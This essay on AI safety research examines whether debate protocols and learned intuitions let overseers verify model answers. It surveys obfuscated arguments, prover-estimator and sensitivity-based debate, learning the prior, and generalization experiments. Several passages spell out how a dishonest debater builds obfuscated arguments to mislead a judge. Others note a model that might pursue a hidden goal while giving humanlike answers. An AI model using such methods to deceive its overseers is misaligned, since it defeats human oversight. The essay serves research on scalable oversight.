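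## Why a correct intuition may not win a debate

Suppose training does favor honesty, and the model learns to recognize sound payroll code in 100 tokens. Before training, it needed 10,000 tokens to work out the answer, and it could show that working to a judge who asked for a justification. Now it has no working to show. If the judge insists on a full trace, the model has to write one after all, and an honest answer takes 10,100 tokens, slightly more than before training.

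Amortization reduces the compute a model needs to reach an answer, but may not reduce the compute it needs to justify that answer. The cost gap is measured between answers that earn equal reward, so it includes the tokens spent on any defense the judge demands. A developer can lower the average by auditing at random. If the judge demands a full trace for one answer in a hundred, an honest answer takes 200 tokens on average. But audits help only if the model can produce a defense. The fourth premise of the amortization argument, that the compiled answer still wins the judge's approval, is therefore most doubtful where a model is right for reasons it can't break into steps.

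### Two ways of knowing

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) hypothesized that there are broadly two ways to know things: reasoning step by step, and learning from data and generalizing. Debate is designed for step-by-step reasoning. When an opponent challenges a claim, the debaters break it into smaller claims until they reach one the judge can check without help.

Amortization tends to replace step-by-step reasoning with pattern recognition. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Beth Barnes described a problem this creates for debate. A heuristic seems reasonable at first and keeps working throughout training, until the model has it as an intuition. In principle, a debater could defend it by stating how well it worked on each half of the training data and inviting the opponent to dispute either figure. But an efficient learner does not keep such records, so neither debater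 could say how well the heuristic worked on any particular part of the data.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the same problem in terms of length. Human judgment and an AI's reasoning are both computations, so under a standard assumption in computer science, human-checkable steps can reproduce the AI's reasoning with at most a polynomial slowdown. Even a modest polynomial slowdown can be too much. If it squares the number of steps, a verdict the AI reaches in 1,000 steps takes a million to justify. The post considers a case in which the human-checkable version is about as long as the model's entire training data, while the learned heuristic is very fast.

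Human experts have this problem too. Barnes and Christiano think that in many cases experts can justifiably be 90 percent confident in a claim but can't prove to a layperson, within a reasonable time, that 90 percent is right. Experts use concepts that shorten their reasoning, and they may trust those concepts because of experience rather than any argument from simpler principles.

### Obfuscated arguments

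Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in place of AI models. Debaters who knew physics argued over problems such as how the water level changes when icebergs containing different things melt. The judges were online workers who had answered every question on a short critical-reasoning test correctly but missed at least one easy physics question.

Dishonest debaters found several ways to mislead the judges, and new rules dealt with most of them. One debater used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice in one part of an argument and the ice plus an air bubble in another. Cross-examination addresses this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the original statement, so the answer can't depend on which meaning becomes convenient later. People can't be copied, so in human debates a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.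 Debaters also steered the discussion away from their weak points. Under the revised rules, a debater can give up a small part of its score to choose which claim to examine next, and an honest debater recovers this by exposing a flaw.

But the new rules did not stop obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments that both debaters know to be flawed somewhere, but whose flaw neither can locate cheaply. A dishonest debater can construct one as follows:

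1. Start with the answer to defend.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would support the answer even if it were false.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and implies the answer, then defend both of these points in the same way.

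After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support nearly any conclusion. Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic. Let $F$ be the false claim to defend and $A$ a statement with even odds of being true. The debater asserts

$$A \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \Rightarrow F.$$

The implication is false if $A$ is true and true if $A$ is false, so exactly one of the two assertions is wrong, but an opponent who doesn't know whether $A$ is true can't tell which. The debater can split each assertion again using new statements that are equally likely to be true or false, so that one assertion in four is false, then one in eight. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and an opponent who picks one at random has less than one chance in a thousand of finding the false one.

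Their best-known illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The debaters are asked whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, which shows that it does, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that there is no factor below $X$ and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently. The honest debater can therefore say only that there is an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof of the primality test.

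Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater might convince the judge that an error in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of the number. Failing to find an error would then be good evidence for the proof, even though failing to find a factor would mean little. They saw no such difference in the physics debates, where they believed they could construct misleading arguments for every question they studied.

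The evidence for this is thin, however. Barnes told Filan that they had not robustly shown it by experiment, or systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in these arguments. They had constructed a number of them, looked them over, and judged that a person could get good at making them.

### What the judge sees

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and the judge has time to check 20 chosen at random. The judge has a 2 percent chance of finding the error. If all 20 steps are correct, a judge who began by thinking that sound and flawed arguments were equally likely would still put the chance of a flaw at 49.5 percent. The judge would have to check 950 steps to have a 95 percent chance of finding the error.

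Honest arguments can also be long, and an error can easily upset them. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest arguments about physics, and each reached around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written down. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to decide correctly at the end of a branch, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

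A debater whose intuition is sound may have to defend a true answer with an argument that differs from its real reasons, so the judge can't identify a liar by noticing such a difference. When it criticizes a false answer, it may have only a sense, from having solved many physics problems, that its opponent's approach is messier than another would be. Barnes suspects that debate works poorly for this kind of knowledge. A bluffing critic can make the same complaint about a sound argument, and the judge can't tell from the debate alone which critic is right.

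A track record would help. If one debater's hunches had been right 90 percent of the time and the other's half the time, the judge could reasonably give the first debater's more weight. But this requires enough similar questions whose answers eventually become known. Lies based on claimed experience may also be hard to sustain. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that has learned to translate without seeing any translations, and expects that a false account of what a text means would soon contradict itself.

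Iterated amplification has the same weakness. The slow system may split a question into subquestions that none of its copies can answer. According to Barnes, it isn't always possible to tell such a split from a good one without expanding the whole tree of questions.

### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate, in which one model writes out every step of the computation behind its answer. A second model points to one step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has $T$ steps, an honest debater needs on the order of $T \log T$ steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited time, and the number of human judgments stays constant as $T$ grows.

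Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for judgments that vary from person to person. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out because of a clear flaw. She must state the probability that a person would agree, say three quarters. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate. This version works best when small errors in the stated probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. If such errors can change the probability of the final answer by $K$ times their size, the number of human judgments and the honest debater's computation both grow with $K^2$.

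These results prevent a dishonest opponent from forcing the honest debater into an intractable computation. But $T$ counts the steps of the human-checkable argument, not the steps of the intuition. For the payroll program, Alice would have to explain in detail how and why every piece of the code works. An excellent intuition would not shorten an honest model's argument, and if that argument is as long as the training data, the model couldn't write it at all.

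*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers whether the debaters could spell out only the disputed parts of an argument. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, each an intuition that takes another 1,000 steps to justify. The full argument has a million steps, but if Bob can identify the bad intuition, Alice needs to write only the 1,000 top-level steps and the 1,000 behind the disputed one. This fails if Alice deliberately uses steps that neither model can evaluate, because Bob then can't tell which one to dispute.

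The post proposes letting Bob set a trap. In the factoring example, Bob multiplies two primes it chose and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the result. If Alice claims to know that there are no factors in a range where Bob put one, Bob can expose the lie. The trap works only if Bob can make a solved problem that Alice can't distinguish from the ones in the debate. That is impossible for some puzzles, such as finding an input that gives a cryptographic hash function a prescribed output, because making a solved example is as hard as solving the puzzle. A commenter pointed out that the fresh copy could answer "I don't know." To count this against Alice, the judge would have to know that the two problems are equally hard, and according to the reply to the comment, nobody has found a useful way to formalize this.

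### Answering with probabilities

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, Bob, the estimator, doesn't need to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob assigns probabilities to them. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and in the final round the judge compares Bob's probability with human judgment. If Alice named the direction correctly, Alice's reward increases with the size of Bob's error.

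Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither model can identify it. Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1, and if Alice does the same in the next round, by at most 0.01. Alice gains almost nothing. Bob can win the debate by expressing his vague sense that something is wrong as probabilities, so this protocol suits intuition better than the others do, at least for the critic.

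The method needs arguments that don't depend too precisely on any particular subclaim. Let $z$ be the correct answers to the subclaims and $M(z)$ the conclusion they support. Now replace $z$ with random answers $z'$, each of which is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every such choice,

$$\Pr\big[M(z') \neq M(z)\big] \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

An honest prover wins against any estimator if it has a stable decomposition and can answer every subclaim in it. An honest estimator wins on average against any dishonest prover, even when the argument is unstable. The protocol rejects true but unstable arguments because it can't distinguish them from false ones. The current version of the theorem dates from July 2026, after three of the coauthors fixed an error in the definition of stability.

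Bob's honest strategy also takes a lot of computation. The proof builds it from calls to Alice's own strategy, and the number of calls grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and more than a billion for ten. This is an upper bound, so a faster strategy may exist, but a speed penalty would heavily penalize an estimator that needed anything close to that much computation. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it needs access to the true answers, so nobody can run it, and the proof doesn't settle whether ordinary training would find such an estimator. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's.

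### Making fragile arguments lose

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* removes these last two limitations with a simpler rule. Alice breaks a claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, and the debate continues on it.

Suppose Alice argues that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If there is no such majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are lies. Bob then has about a one-in-four chance of finding a lie by checking one claim at random. If Alice instead says that 50 papers support the assumption, a single lie is enough to create a false majority, and Bob has only a 2 percent chance of finding it. Under the new rule, Bob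 would object that the argument is too fragile.

The general measure is fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$ such that every set of errors $B$ that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity $\rho$ is the smallest total that makes this possible:

$$\rho = \min_{t \ge 0} \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every such } B.$$

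Bob then picks subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If Alice's conclusion is false, he has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a false subclaim. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, and $\rho$ is 66/17, or about 4. With 50 papers, each gets a weight of 1, and $\rho$ is 50. Bob needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but not which subclaims are false.

In a debate with $d$ levels, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least $1/\rho^d$, so the models have to repeat the debate about $\rho^d$ times. Checking everything would take $q^d$ judgments, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each level. The table applies these formulas to the example, assuming 99 subclaims at every level.

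| Levels | Two-thirds majority ($\rho \approx 4$) | 50 of 99 ($\rho = 50$) | Checking everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50 | 99 |
| 2 | 16 | 2,500 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 64 | 125,000 | 970,299 |

With three levels and a two-thirds majority, Bob has a 95 percent chance of catching a lie after about 190 debates. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question separately.

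These numbers can't be improved much if human judgment is a black box, meaning that the debaters and the judge can learn about it only by asking questions. A judge who is right at least 90 percent of the time needs at least $0.8\,\rho^d$ human judgments, or 52 in the three-level example, even if the judge sees the whole argument and has an honest helper. The proof shows that, for any judge who asks fewer questions, some other pattern of human judgments reverses the conclusion but differs mainly on questions the judge is unlikely to ask.

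The payroll verdict is a bad case for these methods. "The program is correct" is true only if every part works, so an argument with 40 essential parts has a sensitivity of 40. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prover can make an argument about code more stable by supplying many tests, so that the evidence as a whole is convincing even if no single test is. Intuitions that combine many weak cues might be naturally stable in this way, because no single cue determines the answer. But to use that stability in a debate, the model still has to name the cues and answer questions about each one.

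### Could finding flaws become an intuition?

If Bob could learn a code reviewer's sense of where bugs are likely to be, training would amortize the search for flaws. Suppose Bob ranks the steps of a 1,000-step argument by how suspicious they look, and half the time the false step is among the top 20. A judge who checks those 20 has a 50 percent chance of finding the error, compared with 2 percent for 20 steps chosen at random. Bob doesn't have to justify the hunch, only direct the judge to a step that the judge can see is wrong.

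The lower bound doesn't rule this out, because it treats human judgment as a black box. A trained model has learned a great deal about how people judge things, including which claims they tend to reject, and using those regularities to decide where to look would fall outside the black-box assumption. This is an inference from the theorem's conditions, and none of these debate papers proves that it would work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls it implausible that a protocol could use the equivalent of the source code for human judgment, but leaves open whether a weaker relaxation would help.

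The idea has some mathematical support. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies proofs by a single model, with no opponent. In one of its settings, outside answers come from a low-degree polynomial, a function so regular that its values at some points constrain its values elsewhere. The verifier then needs only one outside answer. The paper describes this as a first step toward sources that a simple machine learning model could learn. Human judgment is surely much less regular than a polynomial, so the result shows only that structure can greatly reduce the number of answers the verifier needs.

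A learned sense for flaws would also have limits. Training would teach the dishonest debater to put errors where Bob doesn't look. And if Alice builds the argument from statements that neither model can evaluate, as in the logic example, there may be no pattern for Bob to learn. In the RSA example, sensing which claim is false would require an intuition for factoring. Amortized criticism should therefore work best on ordinary mistakes and on lies that resemble earlier ones.

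### Trusting what the model has learned

Barnes and Christiano conclude that many important decisions can't rest on arguments that debate can verify. For those decisions, developers would need either a restricted kind of argument whose flaws debaters can reliably find, or a way to trust what a model has learned from data. Christiano proposed a scheme for the second option, called learning the prior. Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

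The example is a set of labeled dog photos in which every husky is standing on snow. A network might learn that white pixels in the bottom half of the picture mean "husky," and then fail on a husky standing on grass. A person who had never heard of huskies would find it more plausible that the word refers to a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. The scheme tries to use this human sense of plausibility:

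1. Search for a text $z$ that explains how to label the photos.
2. Score each text by how plausible people find it and how well they could predict the known labels with its help.
3. Give the best text to people, who use it to label a sample of the new photos.
4. Train a fast model to imitate their labels on the rest.

If $D$ is the set of labeled photos, with $x$ a photo and $y$ its label, the search looks for

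$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z)\Big],$$

where $P_H$ is the probability that a person would assign. In practice, models trained to imitate people would estimate these probabilities. The snow rule and the wolf rule fit the labeled photos equally well, so the first term decides between them.

This would amortize the justification along with the answer. For payroll code, $z$ might be a manual on how such programs go wrong. Auditors would judge the manual once, during training, and the fast model would then imitate what an auditor with the manual would say. The model wouldn't have to defend its intuition on every question, because the auditors would already have examined the knowledge behind it.

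It is unclear what $z$ should look like. Written instructions containing everything a vision model knows would be extremely long, and Barnes doubts that language can efficiently convey some kinds of knowledge, such as how proteins fold. Searching through long texts is also hard, because there is no gradient to follow. Alternatively, $z$ could be a neural network with notes explaining what its parts do. But labeling a snow detector as a husky detector would fit the training photos just as well, so people would have to notice that the network's structure doesn't match the note.

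*Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) focuses on the difficulty of judging a very large $z$ as a whole. If $z$ contains 1,000 independent statements, each 99 percent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.004 percent. In reality, many statements depend on one another, and a person can compare only a few at a time, which can be misleading. For example, when a four-sided die is rolled, any two of the statements "1 or 2," "1 or 3" and "1 or 4" are true together a quarter of the time, and so are all three. If the last statement is "2 or 3" instead, any two are still true together a quarter of the time, but all three never are. A dishonest debater could therefore cite accurate facts about pairs of statements to support a false claim about the whole.

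*Notes on Learning the Prior* also reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Irving came to expect that $z$ would have to resemble the network's own weights. The scheme would then depend on people being able to understand those weights, which is the aim of interpretability research. The notes quote Barnes as saying that nobody yet had a version that seemed likely to work. Even if training rewards a model for generalizing as people would, the model might pursue another goal and give humanlike answers only while they served that goal.

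## Questions unlike those in training

A model trained on a million examples to recognize sound payroll code learns what those examples have in common. The fifth premise of the amortization argument is that the model's fast answers stay accurate on questions that share less with the training set, or that the model detects the difference and has enough compute to reason for longer. Whether this premise holds depends on how the question differs from the training examples.

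### Degrees of novelty

A question can depart from the training set to different degrees:

- It can be a new instance of a familiar kind. The model reviews another payroll program, with different names and pay rates.
- It can combine familiar parts in a new way. The program applies a leap-year rule to part-time contracts, and the model has reviewed both rules many times but never a program in which one affects the other.
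- It can be a new kind of question. Someone asks the same model to review the software in an insulin pump.
- Someone may have built it to defeat the intuitions the model has. An embezzler who knows what reviewers look for hides a transfer of fractions of a cent in rounding code that looks like a textbook example.

These categories have no sharp boundaries, and there are other ways to divide unfamiliar questions. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), which studies models that chain facts together, separates new combinations of facts from chains longer than any in training. A payroll program ten times the usual size, for example, might be new only in its length.

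### Stored heuristics or search at run time

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give a simple model of when training should store heuristics in the weights and when it should build an ability to search for an answer at run time. They measure optimization in bits, each of which halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training supplies $P$ bits, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, and the environment contains $N$ kinds of situation. Building an ability to search with $x$ bits at run time uses $f(x)$ of the training bits, and the rest go into tuning heuristics.

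Training has to divide that tuning among all $N$ kinds of situation, while a search at run time works only on the situation at hand. Each situation therefore gets $(P - f(x))/N$ bits from heuristics and $x$ from search, and training chooses

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right] \quad \text{subject to } P - f(x) \ge 0.$$

Suppose each bit of search ability takes 1,000 bits of training, so that $f(x) = 1000x$. The expression in brackets becomes

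$$\frac{P}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{1000}{N}\right)x.$$

With fewer than 1,000 kinds of situation, the coefficient of $x$ is negative, so training should put everything into heuristics, and with more than 1,000 it should put everything into search. The table shows the bits available in each situation when $P$ is one million.

| Kinds of situation | Everything in heuristics | Everything in search |
|---|---|---|
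| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

The all-or-nothing result comes from choosing a straight line for $f$. If search ability gets harder to build as it grows, as with $f(x) = x^2$, the best choice is a mixture of search and heuristics. With 100 kinds of situation, training should build 50 bits of search and use the other 997,500 bits for heuristics. AlphaZero is also a mixture, since it combines a network with tree search.

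The most important assumption is that each situation needs a completely distinct policy, but real questions have a lot in common. If 1 percent of all tuning helps in every situation, heuristics supply at least 10,000 bits per situation however many kinds there are, ten times what search can supply. In this example, heuristics always outperform search once more than 0.1 percent of the tuning is shared. Hubinger and colleagues also admit that $N$ is vague. A million payroll programs are a million situations if we look at the details, but perhaps only 200 if the same mistakes keep recurring.

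They also assume that the difficulty of building a search ability hardly depends on $N$, since search is a general method. This is open to doubt, because to search, a model must also learn what the options are and what would follow from each. If $f(x)$ grew in proportion to $N$, greater diversity would no longer favor search.

Both methods of using bits assume that training has covered the $N$ situations. In a situation that training has not covered, only the shared part of the heuristics helps, whereas the search can start immediately. Training can adjust the heuristics only after the new situation has come up.

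Finally, limits on run-time computation, such as a fixed token budget, cap $x$. If the cap is 50 bits of search, a model facing 10,000 kinds of situation gets 145 bits in each instead of 1,000. Hubinger and colleagues expect a time penalty to have a similar effect, by pushing training toward precomputed heuristics. In the example, if the penalty cancels half the value of every bit of search, search is better only above 2,000 kinds of situation. If it cancels nine tenths, the threshold is 10,000, and if it cancels everything, search is never better. Hubinger and colleagues worried mainly about models that search for ways to achieve an objective their developers never chose, so for them the penalty could be a benefit. For honest answers to unfamiliar questions it is a drawback, because it discourages search, which handles such questions best.

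### Chess positions outside the training data

The chess networks allow an unusually clean test because researchers know exactly which positions a network has never seen. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's preferred move, with nothing forcing it to choose a legal one. The training data excluded about 2.5 million of the 528 million positions, those that can arise only when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece. The network therefore never saw three white queens, for example, or two white bishops on squares of the same color.

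| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-color bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-color bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with 3 to 15 knights and 2 to 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

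The last column exaggerates some of the decline. A puzzle usually has one good move, but an opening position has several, and the network's answer counts as wrong if it is a good move other than Stockfish's. The shuffled starting positions had about 12 possible moves, so a random choice would match Stockfish's about 8 percent of the time. The network's 22.7 percent is well above that. Its move was among Stockfish's ten best 88.8 percent of the time, which is close to the 83 percent expected by chance.

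The network followed the rules much more reliably than it found good moves. It made an illegal move in only 4 of 342 puzzle positions that contained a pinned piece, which cannot move without exposing its own king to attack. On the boards crowded with knights, nine in ten of its moves were legal, but almost none were Stockfish's choice. This is a problem for honesty because a fast model facing unfamiliar questions may keep producing well-formed answers after their quality has collapsed, and a judge who checks mainly the form would see little change.

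Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, or of a related program for variants that Stockfish couldn't play. The network came third of six at standard chess, fifth at Chess960, in which the starting positions are shuffled, and last at Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king. It still won 107 of its 500 Horde games, although to win as Black it had to capture every pawn, a goal it had never been trained for.

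On Lichess, however, the network's rating was about the same at Chess960 (1,571) as at standard chess (1,550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position, while people also rely on patterns and memorized openings. Shuffling the pieces would then weaken both the network and its human opponents. The researchers could not control who played against the network, so the ratings are not a careful experiment. But if the explanation is right, a judge who relies on trained intuition may get worse on the same questions as the model, and comparing the two would not reveal that both had got worse.

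Ruoss and colleagues found a much larger drop. Their smallest network, with 9 million parameters, was rated 2,054 on Lichess at standard chess and 1,539 at Chess960. It played Chess960 against other programs, which fits the idea that opponents that search expose the weakness.

The network's ordinary games give some idea of what a determined opponent could do, although none of these positions was an attack on it. Ruoss and colleagues asked players of National Master level or above to analyze the games of their largest network. The analysts described an aggressive style that sets opponents difficult problems, sometimes with moves that are objectively wrong. This worked well against people, but other programs calculated the refutation, and a single tactical blunder explained most of the losses. Because the network always makes the same choice in the same position, Ruoss and colleagues also could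 not rule out that someone who played it repeatedly would find weaknesses.

### Longer numbers

The success with internalized multiplication is limited evidence about novel questions, because Deng and colleagues trained and tested each network on numbers of one length. Their 99 percent accuracy on nine-digit numbers shows that the network could multiply new nine-digit numbers, but not whether it could multiply ten-digit ones.

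Reinforcement learning on multiplication gives some indication of how far a trained skill extends. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports training two models, each time on numbers of a single length. Both improved quickly at that length and often at nearby ones, but their accuracy dropped sharply on longer numbers. When trained on four-, five- or six-digit numbers, the stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, kept some of the skill on numbers of up to nine digits. Models trained this way can normally write out their working, so a skill stored entirely in the weights might not extend even that far.

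### Combining facts learned separately

For language models, the most thorough tests of new combinations use two-hop questions, which require the model to look up one fact and use it to look up another. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented the facts so no model could have memorized the answers. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing," and then asked in which city Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, training also included the combined question and its answer, both with and without written steps, which gave the models practice at combining facts, and the test used the other 243 pairs.

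The models answered the single-fact questions almost perfectly, and they usually combined the facts correctly when they wrote down the intermediate name. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

One possible reason is that the model stores the second fact in an earlier layer than the first. The computation has then already passed the second fact by the time the first one supplies the intermediate name needed to look it up. If facts are spread evenly over the layers, this should happen only about half the time. Balesni and colleagues forced Llama 3 to learn the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in higher ones, but the test loss remained close to chance. Rewarding the model for representing the intermediate name internally did not help either.

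The same models succeeded under easier conditions. They could combine two invented facts if both had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, a model could often answer the question "Who created Kevin's favorite programming language?"

Later experiments suggest that success depends on practice at using a fact in combination with others. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, separated the people in their training data into those who appeared in contexts that combined facts and those who never did. The model could answer new questions that combined facts about the first group but never about the second, even though it answered 97 percent of single-fact questions correctly.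 None of the nine formats of extra training data they tried changed this.

According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), models could handle an unfamiliar first fact as long as the second lookup followed patterns from training, but failed when it did not. The Python example fits this, since the invented fact comes first and the real one second. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) finds that successful transfer is associated with the network representing facts that appeared only alone in training in the same form, and at the same positions, as facts it was trained to combine.

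Large models do better with real facts, which suggests that compiled skills can sometimes reach beyond practiced combinations. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) built questions from largely unrelated facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Probably few of the answers appear in any training document. The models had to answer without writing out any steps.

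| Model | Two lookups | Three lookups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance with four lookups. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with meaningless filler. Without the filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 percent with two lookups and 18 percent with three, so part of the improvement came from extra computation at run time, even on these questions. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning directly and had to count any response that contained reasoning as wrong, so the Gemini figures are less certain than the others.

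In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling with such questions and proposed a test for 2026. The model has to name the element whose atomic number is the sum of Euler's age at death and the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead, since 76 and 6 make 82. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80 percent of the time with filler and 20 percent without, while Opus 4.5 failed on all 128 attempts.

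A fast payroll reviewer could know that a library changed how it counts days and that part-time pay depends on the count, yet still approve a program that breaks because of the two together. It would see the problem if it wrote down two sentences. Its fast answer therefore falls short of what its own best computation supports, even though it knows the relevant facts and has no inclination to mislead anyone.

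### Breaking a new question into familiar steps

One reply to this evidence is that few questions are new all the way down. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) gives the example of a model that has only ever practiced multiplying single digits, multiplying by ten, and adding. It has never seen a product like 7 × 26, but with written steps it can work it out:

$$7 \times 26 = 7 \times 2 \times 10 + 7 \times 6 = 140 + 42 = 182.$$

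To answer directly, the model would have to learn to multiply one-digit by two-digit numbers as a separate skill. The two-hop experiments show the same thing, since the models that failed to answer directly mostly succeeded once they could write the intermediate name.

A method learned in training can work on much longer problems. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), Mamba, a model with a different architecture from most language models, learned to multiply using written steps and an external tool. It trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and then handled numbers of up to 1,000 digits, the longest tested. But a number 50 times as long takes at least 50 times as many steps, which the model has to carry out at run time.

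Amortization helps here by shortening each step. Suppose the insulin pump review consists of 100 checks that once took 100 tokens each, plus 2,000 tokens to work out which checks to make. If training cuts each check to 5 tokens, the honest answer falls from 12,000 tokens to 2,500. The bluff still takes 80, so the gap between them falls from 11,920 tokens to 2,420.

Errors can accumulate, as in iterated amplification. For all 100 checks to be right 90 percent of the time, each must be right about 999 times in 1,000.

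It is also unclear how a model would find a way to break a new kind of question into parts. In the multiplication experiments, the training data contained a method that works for numbers of any length. Nobody can supply such a method in advance for a new kind of question, and most of the 2,500 tokens in the example go into finding one. A model may have learned good general intuitions about how to divide up problems, but those can also fail on unfamiliar material. For example, a reviewer who divides up pump software as if it were payroll software may never check what happens when the battery runs low.

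### Training on the new questions later

A developer can also collect questions that the fast model gets wrong, have a slow honest system answer them, and train the fast model on those answers. Similar questions that come up later will then resemble its training data.

How well this works seems to depend on how far the new questions are from the old ones. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* also describes training a model on multiplication problems of several lengths at once. When the lengths were close together, the model learned them in sequence, and each longer one began to improve soon after the one before it. With larger gaps, progress stopped for long periods, and accuracy on the longest numbers stayed at zero throughout training. A developer who wants a payroll reviewer to learn about insulin pumps may need intermediate cases.

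Training always lags behind new kinds of question. Suppose the new kinds that appear each month make up 2 percent of all later questions, and the developer needs three months to train on them. At any time, about 6 percent of questions are of a kind the model has not yet been trained on. If those take 10,000 tokens to answer honestly and the rest take 100, the average is about 700 tokens. That average is modest, but an honest answer to one of the new questions still takes as much computation as it would without any amortization.

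Some questions remain unlike those in training even after retraining. The decision whether to approve a particular reactor design comes up once, and the right answer may not be known until it is too late to help. An embezzler can study each new version of the reviewer and change tricks in response. Retraining still has some value against such an opponent, since every change takes work, but it lags behind the newest trick.

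### Slowing down when a question looks unfamiliar

A model that could detect when a question is too unfamiliar for its intuitions to be reliable would need slow reasoning only for those questions. There is some evidence that models can learn to divide their effort. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trains a gate that decides which parts of a chain of reasoning the model writes out and which it handles internally in compressed form. On questions that require several facts from Wikipedia, a small Llama model scored 34.8 percent with an average of 18 written tokens, the same as with 48. The token count excludes the computation in the compressed parts. The gate was also tested on the kind of question it was trained on, so the result shows that a model can learn which steps are hard, but not that it can recognize a question unlike those in its training.

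Recognizing novelty is harder because the detector is also a learned intuition, and the uncertainty probes described earlier lost some accuracy on unfamiliar question sets. Suppose 5 percent of questions are new in a way that matters, and the detector catches 80 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of the familiar ones. The model then reasons at length on 13.5 percent of questions and uses 1,450 tokens on average. Its intuition could have handled about 70 percent of the questions it reasons through at length, and on 1 percent of all questions it relies on intuition when it shouldn't.

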